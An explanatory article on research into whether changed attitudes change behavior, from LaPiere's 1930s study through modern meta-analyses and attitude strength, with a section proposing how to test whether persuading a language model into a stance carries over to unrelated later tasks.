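# When Changed Attitudes Change Behavior: Human Persuasion Research as a Model for Testing Language Models

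## What is an attitude, and how is its effect on behavior tested?

An attitude is a person's overall favorable or unfavorable evaluation of an object, a person, a policy or an action. Social psychologists have measured attitudes since the 1920s, mostly with questionnaires, and for a long time most of them assumed that people act on their attitudes. Advertisers and health authorities assume the same when they try to change behavior by changing minds. Research since the 1930s has found that the link between attitudes and behavior is uneven, and a person whose attitude changes may go on behaving exactly as before. Researchers now ask whether arguing a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, into a position also changes its later work.

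An attitude is different from a stance, an intention and a behavior. Suppose Maria thinks well of her city's buses overall. That evaluation is her attitude. At dinner she says that the city should spend more on them. The position she states is her stance. A stance usually reflects an attitude, but she might say the same thing to please a host who drives a bus. On Sunday evening she decides to take the bus to work the next day. That decision to perform a particular behavior is an intention. On Monday she boards the bus, which is the behavior.

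Any of these links can fail. Maria may like buses but never think of taking one because the stop is too far away, or she may intend to take one and oversleep. Dai and Albarracin, in *It's Time to Do More Research on the Attitude-Behavior Relation*, describe an attitude as a summary evaluation of different beliefs, experiences and feelings, so Maria may find the buses cheap, slow and friendly and still favor them overall. Researchers can't observe that summary directly, so they have to infer it from what she says and does.

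### LaPiere's journey

Between 1930 and 1932, Richard LaPiere, a sociologist at Stanford University, traveled widely across the United States with a young Chinese couple. Prejudice against Chinese people was strong and open at the time, and US law restricted Chinese immigration. According to the University of Frankfurt lecture slides *Attitudes and Behaviour*, they stopped at 67 hotels, auto-camps and tourist homes and at 184 restaurants and cafés. Only one of these 251 establishments, an auto-camp, turned them away. LaPiere judged that the staff at 72 of the restaurants and cafés treated them with more than ordinary consideration.

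Six months after each visit, LaPiere wrote to the establishment and asked, "Will you accept members of the Chinese race as guests in your establishment?" About half replied. Of these 128, 118 answered no, nine were unsure and one answered yes. The visit itself might have influenced the replies, but LaPiere also received similar answers from 128 places the couple had never visited: 113 no, 14 unsure and one yes.

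Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, say that many later writers misread this as proof that attitudes do not guide behavior. For LaPiere, an attitude was a tendency to act in a certain way. He was criticizing questionnaires, which he said could secure only "a verbal reaction to an entirely symbolic situation."

The letters and the visits were in any case hard to compare. A waiter or desk clerk received the couple, while an owner or manager probably answered the letter. LaPiere asked in the letter about "members of the Chinese race" in general, but the staff met two well-dressed, charming people who spoke unaccented English and usually had a white American with them. LaPiere's presence cannot explain everything, since staff served the couple 31 times when he was absent. Turning guests away in person also means a scene and a lost sale, while writing "no" on a form avoids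 both. Finally, LaPiere asked owners whether they would accept Chinese guests, not how they felt about them, so he measured an intention rather than an attitude. In Maria's case, that is the difference between asking "Will you take a bus?" and "Do you like the buses?"

We also cannot tell from LaPiere's figures whether the more hostile owners were more likely to refuse, because nearly every owner who replied wrote that they would refuse, and nearly every establishment served the couple in person. The gap between what people wrote and how the couple was treated was large, but such a gap could occur whether the link between attitude and behavior is weak or fairly strong.

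### Wicker's review

To find out whether people with different attitudes behave differently, a researcher must measure both attitude and behavior in many people. For example, she might ask 200 commuters to rate the buses and then count their bus trips for a month. The usual summary is a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. An *r* of 1 means that trips rise with ratings in a perfect straight line, 0 means that there is no straight-line trend, and −1 means that trips fall as ratings rise, also in a perfect straight line. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other, so an *r* of .60 corresponds to 36 percent and an *r* of .15 to about 2 percent.

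The second figure is roughly the average that the psychologist Allan Wicker reported in 1969, after reviewing studies of attitudes and behavior toward ethnic groups, jobs, breastfeeding and other matters. *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors* (Frymier and Nadler, 2017) counts 42 studies in the review, with correlations from near zero to .60, most of them low. Wicker concluded that attitudes were considerably more likely to be unrelated or only slightly related to behavior than closely related to it.

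Critics disputed this, pointing out that Wicker had drawn mainly on laboratory experiments and that surveys of voters had found a close match between what people thought of candidates and how they voted. In *Attitudes and behavior* (1976), Schuman and Johnson reviewed a broader set of studies and found that most showed a positive relationship between attitudes and behavior. It was large enough to matter, but too small for a questionnaire to replace observing what people do.

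Some of the weak relationship between attitudes and behavior also came from the questions researchers asked. Davidson and Jaccard (1979), whose results Frymier and Nadler reproduce, asked 244 women about their attitudes and then followed them for two years to see who used birth control pills. The women's attitude toward birth control in general correlated with pill use at .08, while their attitude toward using the pill during the next two years correlated with it at .57. Only the question differed, and the second matched the behavior more closely. Psychologists call this match compatibility, and it means that the attitude measure and the behavior should agree in action, target, setting and time. For example, Maria's general liking for buses is a poor guide to whether she catches the 8:10 on Monday. Later work has found a stronger relationship than Wicker did. *Which behaviors do attitudes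 predict?*, a statistical pooling of many studies, reports a mean correlation of .41 under average social pressure and difficulty.

### From correlation to experiment

Even a high correlation between an attitude and a behavior doesn't show why they go together. Suppose Maria likes the buses and rides them. She may ride because she likes them, she may have come to like them by riding, or she may live next to a stop, which leads her both to ride often and to like the buses. A campaign that made people like buses more would increase ridership only if the first explanation were true.

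Festinger (1964), in *Behavioral Support for Opinion Change*, pressed this point on his fellow social psychologists. He was willing to accept that existing attitudes go with behavior, and he cited a study by De Fleur and Westie as a good example. From 250 students they picked 23 in the most prejudiced quarter and 23 in the least prejudiced quarter, and asked each to sign a release for a photograph of himself sitting with a Black person. Among the prejudiced students 18 agreed to less than the average level of use, against nine of the others. That works out to an *r* of about .40, and comparing only the two extremes tends to push the figure up. But these were attitudes the students already had. Whether an attitude that a pamphlet produced this morning will do anything is a different question, and it takes an experiment to answer it. With Maria's fellow commuters, the basic design would run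 as follows:

1. **Random assignment.** The researcher divides the commuters into two groups by lot, so that only chance decides which group gets more people who live near a stop.
2. **Persuasion.** One group reads a leaflet in favor of the buses. The control group reads nothing, or a leaflet about something else.
3. **Attitude measure.** Both groups rate the buses. If this step is missing and behavior does not change, nobody can tell whether the leaflet failed to persuade or the new attitude failed to guide behavior.
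4. **Delay.** Days or months go by.
5. **Behavior measure.** The researcher counts bus trips, preferably from ticket records, since people misremember and like to look consistent.

Researchers usually summarize the result as *d*, the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their average. If the persuaded commuters take 3 trips a week, the others take 2.5, and the standard deviation is 2 trips, then *d* is 0.5 / 2, or 0.25. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Researchers can convert *d* into *r* and back, so neither number is a sign of cause and effect. Random assignment allows them to conclude that the leaflet changed behavior, but does not by itself show that it did so by changing the attitude. A leaflet with a timetable on the back, for example, might increase bus trips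 without making anyone like buses more.

Early experimenters often stopped at the third step. In *The Measurement of Change in Social Attitude*, Thurstone showed schoolchildren in one town a film favorable to Chinese culture and children in another town a film that critics had called unfriendly. Their answers on an attitude scale moved in opposite directions, but the study did not test how the children would act on meeting a Chinese person. More than thirty years later, Festinger and many helpers searched at length for studies that had measured whether a change in attitude also changed behavior, and they found three.

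The most instructive of the three comes from Nathan Maccoby and colleagues, who interviewed mothers with one child between three and twelve months old and asked when toilet training should begin. Three weeks later they interviewed the mothers again, after a randomly chosen half had read a pamphlet that argued for waiting until 24 months. They repeated the question after about six months, and about a year after the start they asked when training had actually begun. Festinger reanalyzed the answers of the 68 mothers, 34 in each group, who had started training by then.

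| Average change from the mother's first answer, in months | No pamphlet | Pamphlet |
|---|---|---|
| Age she recommended, second interview | −0.2 | +2.3 |
| Age she recommended, six months later | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| Age at which she actually began | +2.0 | +1.2 |

The pamphlet changed mothers' opinions immediately, and some of the change lasted, but it had no visible effect on their behavior. Mothers who read it started toilet training 1.2 months later than they had first recommended, which would have looked like a success without a control group. But mothers who never saw it started 2.0 months later than they had first recommended, so the small difference between the groups was in the opposite direction from the one the pamphlet was meant to produce. Something in ordinary family life delays toilet training whether or not mothers have read the pamphlet.

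Festinger checked whether the table left out the most persuaded mothers because they were still waiting at the last interview. Nearly the same share had begun in both groups, 34 of 45 in the pamphlet group and 34 of 47 in the control group. The small sample is a more serious problem. By the six-month interview, the gap in opinion between the groups had shrunk from 2.5 months to 0.8, and a difference in behavior of about that size would be easy to miss with 34 mothers to compare on each side. The study is therefore good evidence against a large effect, but only weak evidence against a small one.

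Festinger's other two cases fit the design less well. One compared foremen who had taken a leadership course with a similar group who had not. The other, on dental hygiene, relied on pupils' reports of their own brushing, and Festinger had to reinterpret questions about worry as a measure of opinion. Even so, he concluded from the three cases that the "obvious" link between a changed attitude and later behavior probably does not exist. He allowed that a less obvious link might exist and called for more research.

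More recent research on implicit measures shows the same distinction with far more data. These tests infer an attitude indirectly, for instance from how fast people pair words. Dai and Albarracin report that implicit measures correlate modestly with behavior, at .10 to .28 across four meta-analyses. But when Forscher and colleagues (2019) pooled experiments that tried to change people's scores on these measures, they found that the scores changed but behavior overall did not.

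### The same experiment on a language model

A language model takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. Its output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that developers adjust during training until the model's output is what they want. They stay fixed in ordinary use. The context is the text available to the model when it produces its next output, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far.

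Suppose a user spends an hour arguing a model into the stance that cities should fund buses before roads. The conversation changes the model's context but not its weights. The context now holds the user's arguments and the model's concessions, which can affect whatever the model writes next. A new conversation starts without that text, so the persuasion is lost unless it is carried over in one of two ways. Software may store some of the text and insert it into later conversations, as the memory features of chatbots do, or a developer may retrain the model on the exchange, which changes the weights. Maria's brain, by contrast, keeps some trace of a good argument without anyone having to store it for her.

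In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) define a shift as the difference between p(y | x, ∅), the probability that a model gives answer y to question x with nothing before it, and p(y | x, c), the same probability after context c. They asked a model a question, had it debate, read or do research, and then asked again. They also measured behavior by having the model say which action it would take or choose among software tools whose use implied a position. After debates, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, shifted its stated position in 54.7 percent of cases and its behavior in 40.6 percent. Asking a model what it would do resembles LaPiere's letter more than his visits, so the tool choices are better evidence. Geng and colleagues also caution that neither measure necessarily matches anything inside the model, which is a reason to speak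 of a model's stance and leave open whether it has an attitude.

Their behavior tasks concerned the topic under discussion. For example, a model that had come to favor veganism might pick a vegan restaurant. Carryover is the effect of an induced stance on a later, unrelated task, so a test of carryover needs a different last step. The researcher runs the whole test many times, each time from a fresh context. Some runs contain the hour of argument about buses, and others contain a neutral conversation of the same length. The model then states its position, works through some filler text, and gets an unrelated job, such as correcting a computer program. The researcher scores the work and compares the two sets of runs.

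The neutral conversation serves as the control, like the mothers who got no pamphlet, because a long context may change a model's work whatever it is about. The delay has no exact counterpart. A model left idle for a month with the same weights and context is in the same state as before, so only intervening text can stand in for the passage of time. The experimenter can put the same model through both conditions. Festinger's colleagues did not have this advantage, because a person like Maria cannot return to her state before she read a leaflet. But a thousand runs of one model all measure a single subject, so they give no direct evidence about how another model would behave.

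## How much does behavior change when an attitude changes?

Festinger could find only three experiments on this question in 1964. Reviewers have since pooled dozens, most of them about health. On average, interventions that change people's attitudes by about half a standard deviation also change their behavior by somewhat more than a third of one. But an intervention can also change behavior in other ways, so the change in attitude doesn't account for all of this effect. Correlations give a first idea of how much behavior change to expect from the attitude change alone.

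### What the correlations suggest

Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior*, pooled 88 studies and concluded that attitudes "significantly and substantially predict future behavior." The average correlation usually quoted from that review is .38. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, draw on six more recent meta-analyses (statistical poolings of many studies) and arrive at a correlation of .30 across 426 studies. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in behavior that is associated with variation in attitude, which is between 9 and 14 percent. Kraus found higher correlations when people reported their own behavior, so some of the correlation may come from people describing themselves consistently.

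The studies behind the .30 measured attitudes first and behavior later, which helps, but not enough. Maria may like the buses in March because she rode them in February, and ride them in April out of habit. To deal with this, researchers control for past behavior. In effect, they ask whether, among commuters who used to ride equally often, the ones who like the buses more go on to ride more. The answer is a partial correlation. If A is the attitude, P is past trips and F is future trips, then

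partial *r* = (r_AF − r_AP × r_PF) / √((1 − r_AP²)(1 − r_PF²))

Suppose that liking correlates at .30 with both past and future trips, and that past and future trips correlate at .60. The partial correlation between liking and future trips, controlling for past trips, is (.30 − .18) / √(.91 × .64), or about .16, roughly half the original correlation. Conner and Norman report a similar partial correlation of .14 across the 239 studies that allowed the calculation.

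They call this a medium-sized effect because they use .02, .15 and .35 as the benchmarks for small, medium and large partial correlations. But in the statistician Jacob Cohen's scheme, those are the benchmarks for f², which is the squared partial correlation divided by one minus that square. A partial correlation of .14 gives an f² of .02, which is a small effect in Cohen's scheme.

The .14 figure may also be too low, for two reasons. If Maria's liking for buses made her ride last year, then controlling for last year's trips removes some of the influence we want to measure. Researchers also usually measure past and future behavior with the same question, and the quirks of that question make the two look more alike than they are.

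Behavior correlates more strongly with attitudes about whether an activity is pleasant (.30) than with attitudes about whether it is useful or healthy (.19). In another meta-analysis that Conner and Norman cite, the figures are .13 and .05 after controlling for past behavior. Maria's enjoyment of the ride therefore seems to predict her future trips better than her belief that buses are good for the city.

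As Festinger did, Sheeran and Webb (2016) warn in *The Intention-Behavior Gap* that such figures do not show how much behavior will change when someone changes the attitude.

### What the experiments found

*The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions* (Sheeran and colleagues, 2016) is the largest review of experiments on attitudes. It included a study only if the researchers had randomly assigned people to conditions, found that the intervention produced a statistically significant change in attitude, and later measured intentions or behavior. That left 87 interventions.

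Other reviewers did the same for intentions. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) covers 47 experiments that significantly strengthened people's intentions. *Experimental evidence for the intention-behavior relationship in the physical activity domain* (Rhodes and Dickau, 2012) covers 11 such experiments on exercise, and *Effective techniques for changing physical activity and healthy eating intentions and behaviour* (McDermott, Oliver and colleagues, 2016) covers 25 on exercise and diet.

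| Review | Experiments or interventions | What had to change | Change in it (*d*) | Change in behavior (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheeran and colleagues | 87 | Attitude | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Webb and Sheeran | 47 | Intention | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Rhodes and Dickau | 11 | Intention | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott and colleagues | 25 | Intention | 0.64 | 0.41 |

In every review, behavior changed, but by less than the attitude or intention did. This gap is easiest to explain for intentions, because people who intend to do something may still forget, run out of time or find it harder than they expected. For exercise, *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* reports a gap of 48 percent between intention and behavior and attributes it to people who intend to exercise but do not. Webb and Sheeran also found smaller effects when people had less control over the behavior and when they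 performed it in conditions that favor habit.

Habit may also explain why, in the attitude experiments, Sheeran and colleagues found smaller effects on things people do often to stay healthy, such as watching their diet, than on things they do rarely, such as going for cancer screening. Interventions also did better at getting people to do more of something than less of it. The low figure for exercise, 0.15, may be due to the particular experiments rather than to exercise being habitual, since it comes from only 11 experiments and McDermott and colleagues got 0.41 from a set of studies that also included exercise.

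Webb and Sheeran typically found larger effects when researchers measured behavior objectively than when they relied on people's own reports. This is the opposite of what we would expect if participants had merely claimed to have changed.

### What the reviewers left out

All four reviews exclude experiments in which the attitude or intention did not change, because those experiments cannot show how such a change affects behavior. A health authority should therefore not expect an effect of 0.38 from its next campaign. Conner and Norman cite a meta-analysis by Steinmetz and colleagues of 70 interventions designed to change attitudes, whether or not they succeeded. The average change in attitude was 0.24, about half the figure for the experiments selected for success, and effects tend to be smaller still outside the laboratory.

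Selecting experiments for statistical significance also exaggerates how much attitudes changed. Suppose many experiments test the same bus leaflet, each with 50 people per group, and the leaflet's true effect on attitudes is 0.25. Their estimates would vary around 0.25 with a standard error of about 0.2, and an estimate would have to reach about 0.4 to be significant. Only about one experiment in four would produce an estimate that large. A reviewer who included only those experiments would conclude that the leaflet changes attitudes by more than 0.4, when its true effect is 0.25.

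The effect on the behavior column is harder to judge. If random assignment happened to put more people who already liked the bus in the leaflet group, that group would both report a better attitude and ride more, so chance would inflate both figures. It would probably inflate the attitude figure more, because the reviewers selected studies by their attitude change. In that case, the true changes in attitude were smaller than the table shows, and the gap between attitude change and behavior change may be smaller too.

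### Behavior can change without the intention

Webb and Sheeran also examined 15 experiments that had failed to change intentions significantly. Intentions changed by an average of only 0.07, yet, as Conner and Norman report, behavior still changed by 0.20. So the interventions must have worked partly in some way other than changing intentions. They may have taught people how to perform the behavior, reminded them at the right moment or made them more confident that they could do it.

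The successful experiments changed intentions by 0.59 more than the failed ones did, and behavior by 0.16 more. If the two groups were otherwise alike, more than half of the 0.36 change in behavior would have happened without the stronger intentions. This comparison is crude, because nobody assigned experiments to the groups at random, and the groups may have differed in technique or in the behavior they targeted. Some of the failed interventions also probably strengthened intentions a little, but chance error in the measurement hid the effect.

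However, larger changes in intention tended to accompany larger changes in behavior. The correlation was .57 across Webb and Sheeran's experiments, and Rhodes and Dickau found .50. The changes in intention may have caused some of the change in behavior. But the correlation could also arise if more intensive programs strengthened people's intentions while also giving them better skills and more reminders, which could change behavior themselves.

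The correlations allow a similar check on attitudes. If the whole correlation of .30 were causal, one standard deviation more liking for buses would lead to .30 of a standard deviation more riding. An attitude change of 0.47 would then change behavior by .30 × 0.47, or 0.14. The interventions in Sheeran and colleagues' review changed behavior by an average of 0.38. The correlation can be higher than .30, since Glasman and Albarracín (2006) found that some attitudes guide behavior better than others, but even at .57 the expected change would be only 0.27. Either the interventions did other things besides changing attitudes, or the published results are too large. Both seem likely to me in any literature built this way, and we can't tell from these figures how much each contributes.

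### Why mediation analysis does not settle the matter

Researchers often use mediation analysis to try to find out how much of an intervention's effect on behavior came through the attitude. They estimate the intervention's effect on the attitude (*a*) and how much behavior rises with the attitude among people in the same condition (*b*). The product *ab* is the indirect effect, the part of the change in behavior that supposedly came through the attitude. The rest is the direct effect.

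Sheeran and colleagues used this method to test whether changed attitudes affected behavior by changing intentions, and found that they did so only partly. Webb and Sheeran also found that intentions accounted for part of the effect on behavior.

Random assignment decides who gets the leaflet, so *a* is a fair estimate of what the leaflet did. The estimate of *b* is less reliable because commuters within the leaflet group were not randomly assigned to like the buses. Those who like them more may differ in many other ways from those who like them less.

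An invented case shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose that liking the buses has no effect on riding them. People who live near a stop both like the buses more and ride them more, and for that reason alone, each additional standard deviation of liking is associated with .3 standard deviations more trips. The leaflet raises liking by 0.5 standard deviations, and the timetable on its back raises trips by 0.15 standard deviations. The researcher computes *ab* as 0.5 × .3 = 0.15, which equals the total effect on trips. She concludes that the leaflet worked entirely by making people like the buses, when the timetable caused the whole increase.

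She could have corrected for how far each person lived from a stop if she had asked, but she can't correct for factors she didn't think to ask about.

Conner and Norman describe a booklet by Hillhouse and colleagues meant to reduce indoor tanning. The researchers gave it to randomly chosen female students who used tanning beds. A month later, these students had a less favorable attitude toward tanning than the control group, and after six months they were tanning less often. Using a mediation analysis, the researchers attributed the drop in tanning to the change in attitude. This is more convincing because they measured the attitude five months before the behavior rather than at the same time. Still, some students might have cut down during the first month and come to think less of tanning as a result. The booklet also weakened students' intentions to tan, and the researchers did not test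 whether the change in attitude reduced tanning by weakening those intentions.

A better design would randomly assign commuters to receive the arguments for buses, the timetable, both or neither. If the arguments alone increased bus trips, the timetable could not be the reason. Conner and Norman call for more experiments of this kind, with a single technique aimed at a small number of causes, because most interventions combine several techniques. Even then, the researcher randomizes the arguments and not the attitude, so the arguments might have increased trips through some effect other than the change in attitude.

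### When the scores change and behavior does not

*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) pooled 492 studies with 87,418 participants and included experiments whether or not scores on those measures changed. A review limited to successful persuasion cannot show how often a measured attitude changes without a change in behavior.

Experimenters have tried to shift scores on these speeded pairing tests by, for example, showing people pictures of admired Black people and disliked White people. Procedures that directly countered an association in this way reduced the bias by 0.23 on average but changed behavior by only 0.10. In the 63 samples with enough data for a mediation analysis, Forscher and colleagues found no sign that changes in the scores had led to changes in behavior.

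Procedures that threatened people's sense of who they were produced the reverse pattern. The six that included a behavioral measure changed behavior by 0.39 but barely changed implicit scores. As in Webb and Sheeran's 15 failures, behavior changed without a change in its supposed cause.

This is weaker evidence about attitudes in general than it may look. Implicit scores are only one way to measure an attitude, and in these studies they correlated with behavior at just .09. Multiplying .09 by the 0.23 change in implicit scores gives an expected change in behavior of 0.02, which an analysis of 63 samples could easily miss. Forscher and colleagues also counted hypothetical and intended acts as behavior, including willingness to join an imaginary drinking game, so some of their outcomes are closer to the replies to LaPiere's letter than to what happened on his visits. They also note that an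 unmeasured influence can hide mediation, although it more often creates a false appearance of it.

The study does show that changing a score that correlates with behavior doesn't guarantee that the behavior will change. The same is true of questionnaire scores.

### Matching the attitude to the act

Some attitudes fail to predict a behavior because they are about something else. Compatibility between an attitude and a behavior has four elements: action, target, setting and time. In *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) reviewed the existing research and found strong relationships only where the attitude and the behavior matched closely on at least the target and the action.

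These elements help explain the birth control results in *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation* (Davidson and Jaccard, 1979). The general question had a much broader target than the pill and specified no action or time. A woman may strongly approve of birth control but use another method, or want a child next year. The question that specified the target, action and time predicted pill use far better. Questions about the pill itself, which were between these two in specificity, also predicted use, according to a caption in Macmillan's *Predicting Behavior*. *Population psychology*, an earlier survey of 270 married women, found that less specific attitude measures also matched the women's intentions less closely.

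Matching the attitude question closely to the behavior improves prediction, but it can make the prediction less informative. A woman who has already decided to take the pill for the next two years will naturally speak well of doing so. Asking about her attitude is then close to asking about her plans, and we learn little from a high correlation about what made her decide.

The experimental averages above come mostly from cases where attitude and behavior match closely, because researchers on health behavior usually measure the attitude toward the specific act they are trying to promote. A researcher who changes people's attitudes toward public transport in general, and then counts their trips on one bus line, should expect a smaller change in behavior.

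### Adding up many acts

Testing how a broad attitude relates to behavior requires a broad measure of behavior. Whether Maria rides the bus on a particular Monday depends on the weather, her alarm clock and many other things unrelated to her view of buses. These influences tend to cancel out over many occasions and many kinds of act.

Weigel and Newman (1976), in *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure*, measured the environmental attitudes of 44 residents of a medium-sized town and, over the next eight months, gave them various opportunities to help the environment. Kallgren and Wood (1986), in *Access to attitude-relevant information in memory as a determinant of attitude-behavior consistency*, later measured similar acts in a similar way: signing and circulating petitions, and recycling bottles, cans and other metal over several weeks.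 As Weigel and Newman had expected, the attitudes they measured matched behavior better when they combined the acts into a broader measure.

A short calculation shows how large the gain can be. Let *r* be the attitude's correlation with a single act, *k* the number of acts and *c* the average correlation between one act and another. Put every act on the same scale, with a standard deviation of 1, and add them up. The attitude's covariance with the total is then *k* times *r*. The total has a variance of *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*c*, because each act contributes 1 and each pair of acts contributes twice their correlation. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the variance gives the attitude's correlation with the index:

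r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

With *r* = .15 (about the average that Wicker found in 1969), *c* = .20 and ten acts, the numerator is .15 × 3.16, or .47, and the denominator is √2.8, or 1.67. The correlation between the attitude and the index is therefore about .28. The attitude accounts for 2 percent of the variation in one act but 8 percent of the variation in the index.

| Number of acts | Correlation of the attitude with the index |
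|---|---|
| 1 | .15 |
| 2 | .19 |
| 5 | .25 |
| 10 | .28 |
| 50 | .32 |

The gain shrinks with each act the researcher adds, and the correlation cannot rise above *r* / √*c*, which here is .34. The gain also depends on the acts being fairly different from one another. If they correlated at .60 instead of .20, ten acts would raise the correlation only to .19, because the later acts would mostly repeat information from the first few.

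The same arithmetic applies to experiments. If a leaflet changes each of ten acts by a *d* of 0.10, it changes the index by about 0.19, and the researcher needs less than a third as many participants to detect the effect as with a single act. The index makes a small change in behavior easier to detect but doesn't make it any larger. The index helps only if the leaflet affects most of the acts. If the leaflet changes just two of the ten by 0.10, the effect on the index is about 0.04, and the researcher would have done better to measure either of those two acts alone.

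## What makes an attitude strong enough to guide behavior?

Suppose Maria and her neighbor Tom both rate taking the bus to work at 6 out of 7, but on Monday Maria takes the bus and Tom drives. They answered the same specific question, so a mismatch between question and act cannot explain the difference. A psychologist might suspect that Maria's attitude is stronger than Tom's, though no more favorable.

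In 1995 the psychologists Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty defined attitude strength as durability and impact. A durable attitude lasts over time and resists persuasion. An attitude with impact guides behavior and affects how a person interprets new information. Tormala and Rucker explain in *Attitudes* (2025) that researchers should distinguish these defining features from predictors of strength. For example, Maria's certainty about the buses may help her attitude last, but it is not part of the definition of strength, just as smoking predicts lung disease but is not part of its definition.

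### The predictors

Howe and Krosnick listed eleven predictors of attitude strength in a 2017 review, which Conner, Wilding and Norman (2022) cite in *Testing predictors of attitude strength as determinants of attitude stability*.

| Predictor | What it would mean for Maria |
|---|---|
| Accessibility | How quickly her view of the buses comes to mind |
| Certainty | How sure she is of that view |
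| Importance | How much she cares about it |
| Ambivalence | How far she has both good and bad reactions |
| Cognitive-affective inconsistency | How far her beliefs about the buses differ from her feelings |
| Knowledge volume | How much she knows about them |
| Extremity | How far her view is from neutral |
| Intensity | How strong an emotion they arouse in her |
| Moral conviction | How far she sees riding as a matter of right and wrong |
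| Elaboration | How carefully she has thought about them |
| Vested interest | How much the bus service affects her own life |

Ambivalence and inconsistency usually go with weaker attitudes, and the other nine with stronger ones.

Accessibility is on the list mainly because of Russell Fazio, who argued that an attitude guides behavior when it comes to mind at the right moment. If Maria's liking for the bus comes to mind as it pulls up, she may simply board. She may also see a half-empty bus as peaceful rather than slow. In 1982 Fazio and colleagues had some people rate a set of puzzles once, and had others rate them and then copy their answers onto two more forms. The second group later gave their opinions faster. Copying had taught them nothing new about the puzzles, so repetition alone had made their attitudes more accessible. In a later model, Fazio proposed that accessible attitudes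 matter most when people have little time or reason to deliberate.

Fazio and a colleague also timed townspeople's answers about the candidates months before the 1984 US presidential election. The faster people answered, the better their answers predicted their votes. But someone who has voted Republican for thirty years will probably both answer quickly and vote Republican again, so the speed of the answer may not cause the vote.

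Certainty is hard to separate from accessibility. Tormala and Rucker describe experiments in which people read statements about a stranger. Some formed an impression as they read, while others judged the statements on another dimension and had to form an opinion afterwards from memory. The first group's attitudes were more certain and more accessible, and their intentions matched their attitudes more closely. Either the certainty or the accessibility could have produced the closer match.

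People attach more importance to an attitude when it touches their interests, values or identity. In an experiment by Boninger and colleagues, people who imagined and drew themselves in a car accident later rated traffic safety as more important than people who had imagined a disappointing vacation. Krosnick (1988), in *The Role of Attitude Importance in Social Evaluation*, reanalyzed data from three US presidential campaigns and found that policy attitudes had a larger effect on candidate preferences when those attitudes were more important to voters. Studies had long offered little support for this idea, but their methods were less suitable for testing it.

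Importance and certainty can also have different effects. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008), in *Emerging perspectives on the structure and function of attitude strength*, describe a study in which people who were certain of a policy attitude or considered it important were more likely to say they would vote, but only importance predicted whether they voted.

An ambivalent person has both favorable and unfavorable reactions to the same thing. An ordinary rating scale can hide this, because a commuter who rates the buses at the midpoint may not care about them, or may love the fares and hate the delays. Researchers also distinguish having mixed reactions from feeling torn. In one study that Tormala and Rucker describe, people read twelve traits of a stranger, ranging from all good to all bad. They felt most torn when seven traits were good and five were bad, not when the traits were evenly split.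 In *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, Luttrell, Petty and Briñol found that among Florida voters asked about abortion, the link between certainty and stable opinions depended on how ambivalent the voters were.

### Attitudes formed in the laboratory

Most of these studies concern attitudes that people already had. An attitude that an experimenter has just induced, in a person or perhaps in a language model, lacks that history. In *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, Glasman and Albarracín therefore pooled only studies in which people met something new, such as an unfamiliar puzzle, an unknown product or a proposal for comprehensive exams at their university. Participants learned about it, reported an attitude, and then had a chance to act. The review covers 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 participants and excludes studies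 that measured only intentions.

The new attitudes correlated with later behavior at .51 on average. Kraus's average was .38, but Glasman and Albarracín point out that Kraus found nearly the same correlation as theirs in studies that closely matched the attitude to the behavior. In some conditions, the researchers pooled people who had read arguments for a proposal with people who had read arguments against it, so persuasion had helped create the differences in attitude. Even so, the .51 correlation doesn't measure how much behavior changed.

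Glasman and Albarracín propose two ways a new attitude can lead to later behavior. A person may recall the attitude, which is easier if she has stated it several times or has direct experience with what it concerns. Or she may form her opinion again when she has to act. In that case, the first attitude predicts her behavior only if she reaches the same opinion, which is more likely if she is confident of it, has heard only one side, and has based it on information that still matters when she acts.

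The data fit this account fairly well. Within the same reports, accessibility and stability were almost unrelated, with a correlation of .06. Stating an attitude repeatedly was associated with quick recall, while one-sided information was associated with stability but not with quick recall. The paths overlap somewhat, because repetition also seemed to make attitudes more stable. The evidence for each step is thin, since the analyses of recall each drew on only three sets of results and some correlations in the stability analysis came from as few as six conditions.

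The stability path also has a less exciting interpretation. Suppose that commuters act on whatever attitude they hold on the day, and that this attitude correlates with riding at .60. If last month's attitude affects riding only through today's, then

correlation of last month's attitude with riding = .60 × correlation between the two attitudes

If last month's attitude correlates with today's at .90, it correlates with riding at .54. If it correlates with today's at .50, it correlates with riding at only .30. Today's attitude influences riding equally in both cases, so last month's answers predict riding better in the first case only because they still describe people's attitudes when the behavior happens.

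The main contrasts, as correlations between attitude and behavior, are these:

| Feature of the condition | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude and act equally public or private | .37 | .54 |
| Focus on feelings or reasons suited the act | .23 | .56 |
| One-sided information | .43 | .55 |
| Question about the act, not just its object | .44 | .58 |
| Attitude stated more than once | .48 | .59 |
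| Direct experience with the object | .52 | .41 |

The first two rows leave out intermediate cases. In Leippe and Elkin's experiments, which provide a typical mismatch for the first row, some students expected to discuss their view with someone but then acted in private. An opinion shaped for an audience may poorly predict what a person does alone.

The second row shows the largest contrast in the table. In Millar and Tesser's study, people thought about either how some puzzles made them feel or why they liked them. They later either played with the puzzles or used them to practice for a test of analytical ability. Thinking about feelings matches play, and thinking about reasons matches practice. The .23 for poor matches is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from .10 to .35. The effect of matching also shrank when Glasman and Albarracín controlled for other differences between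 studies, and it was no longer significant once they counted each group of participants only once.

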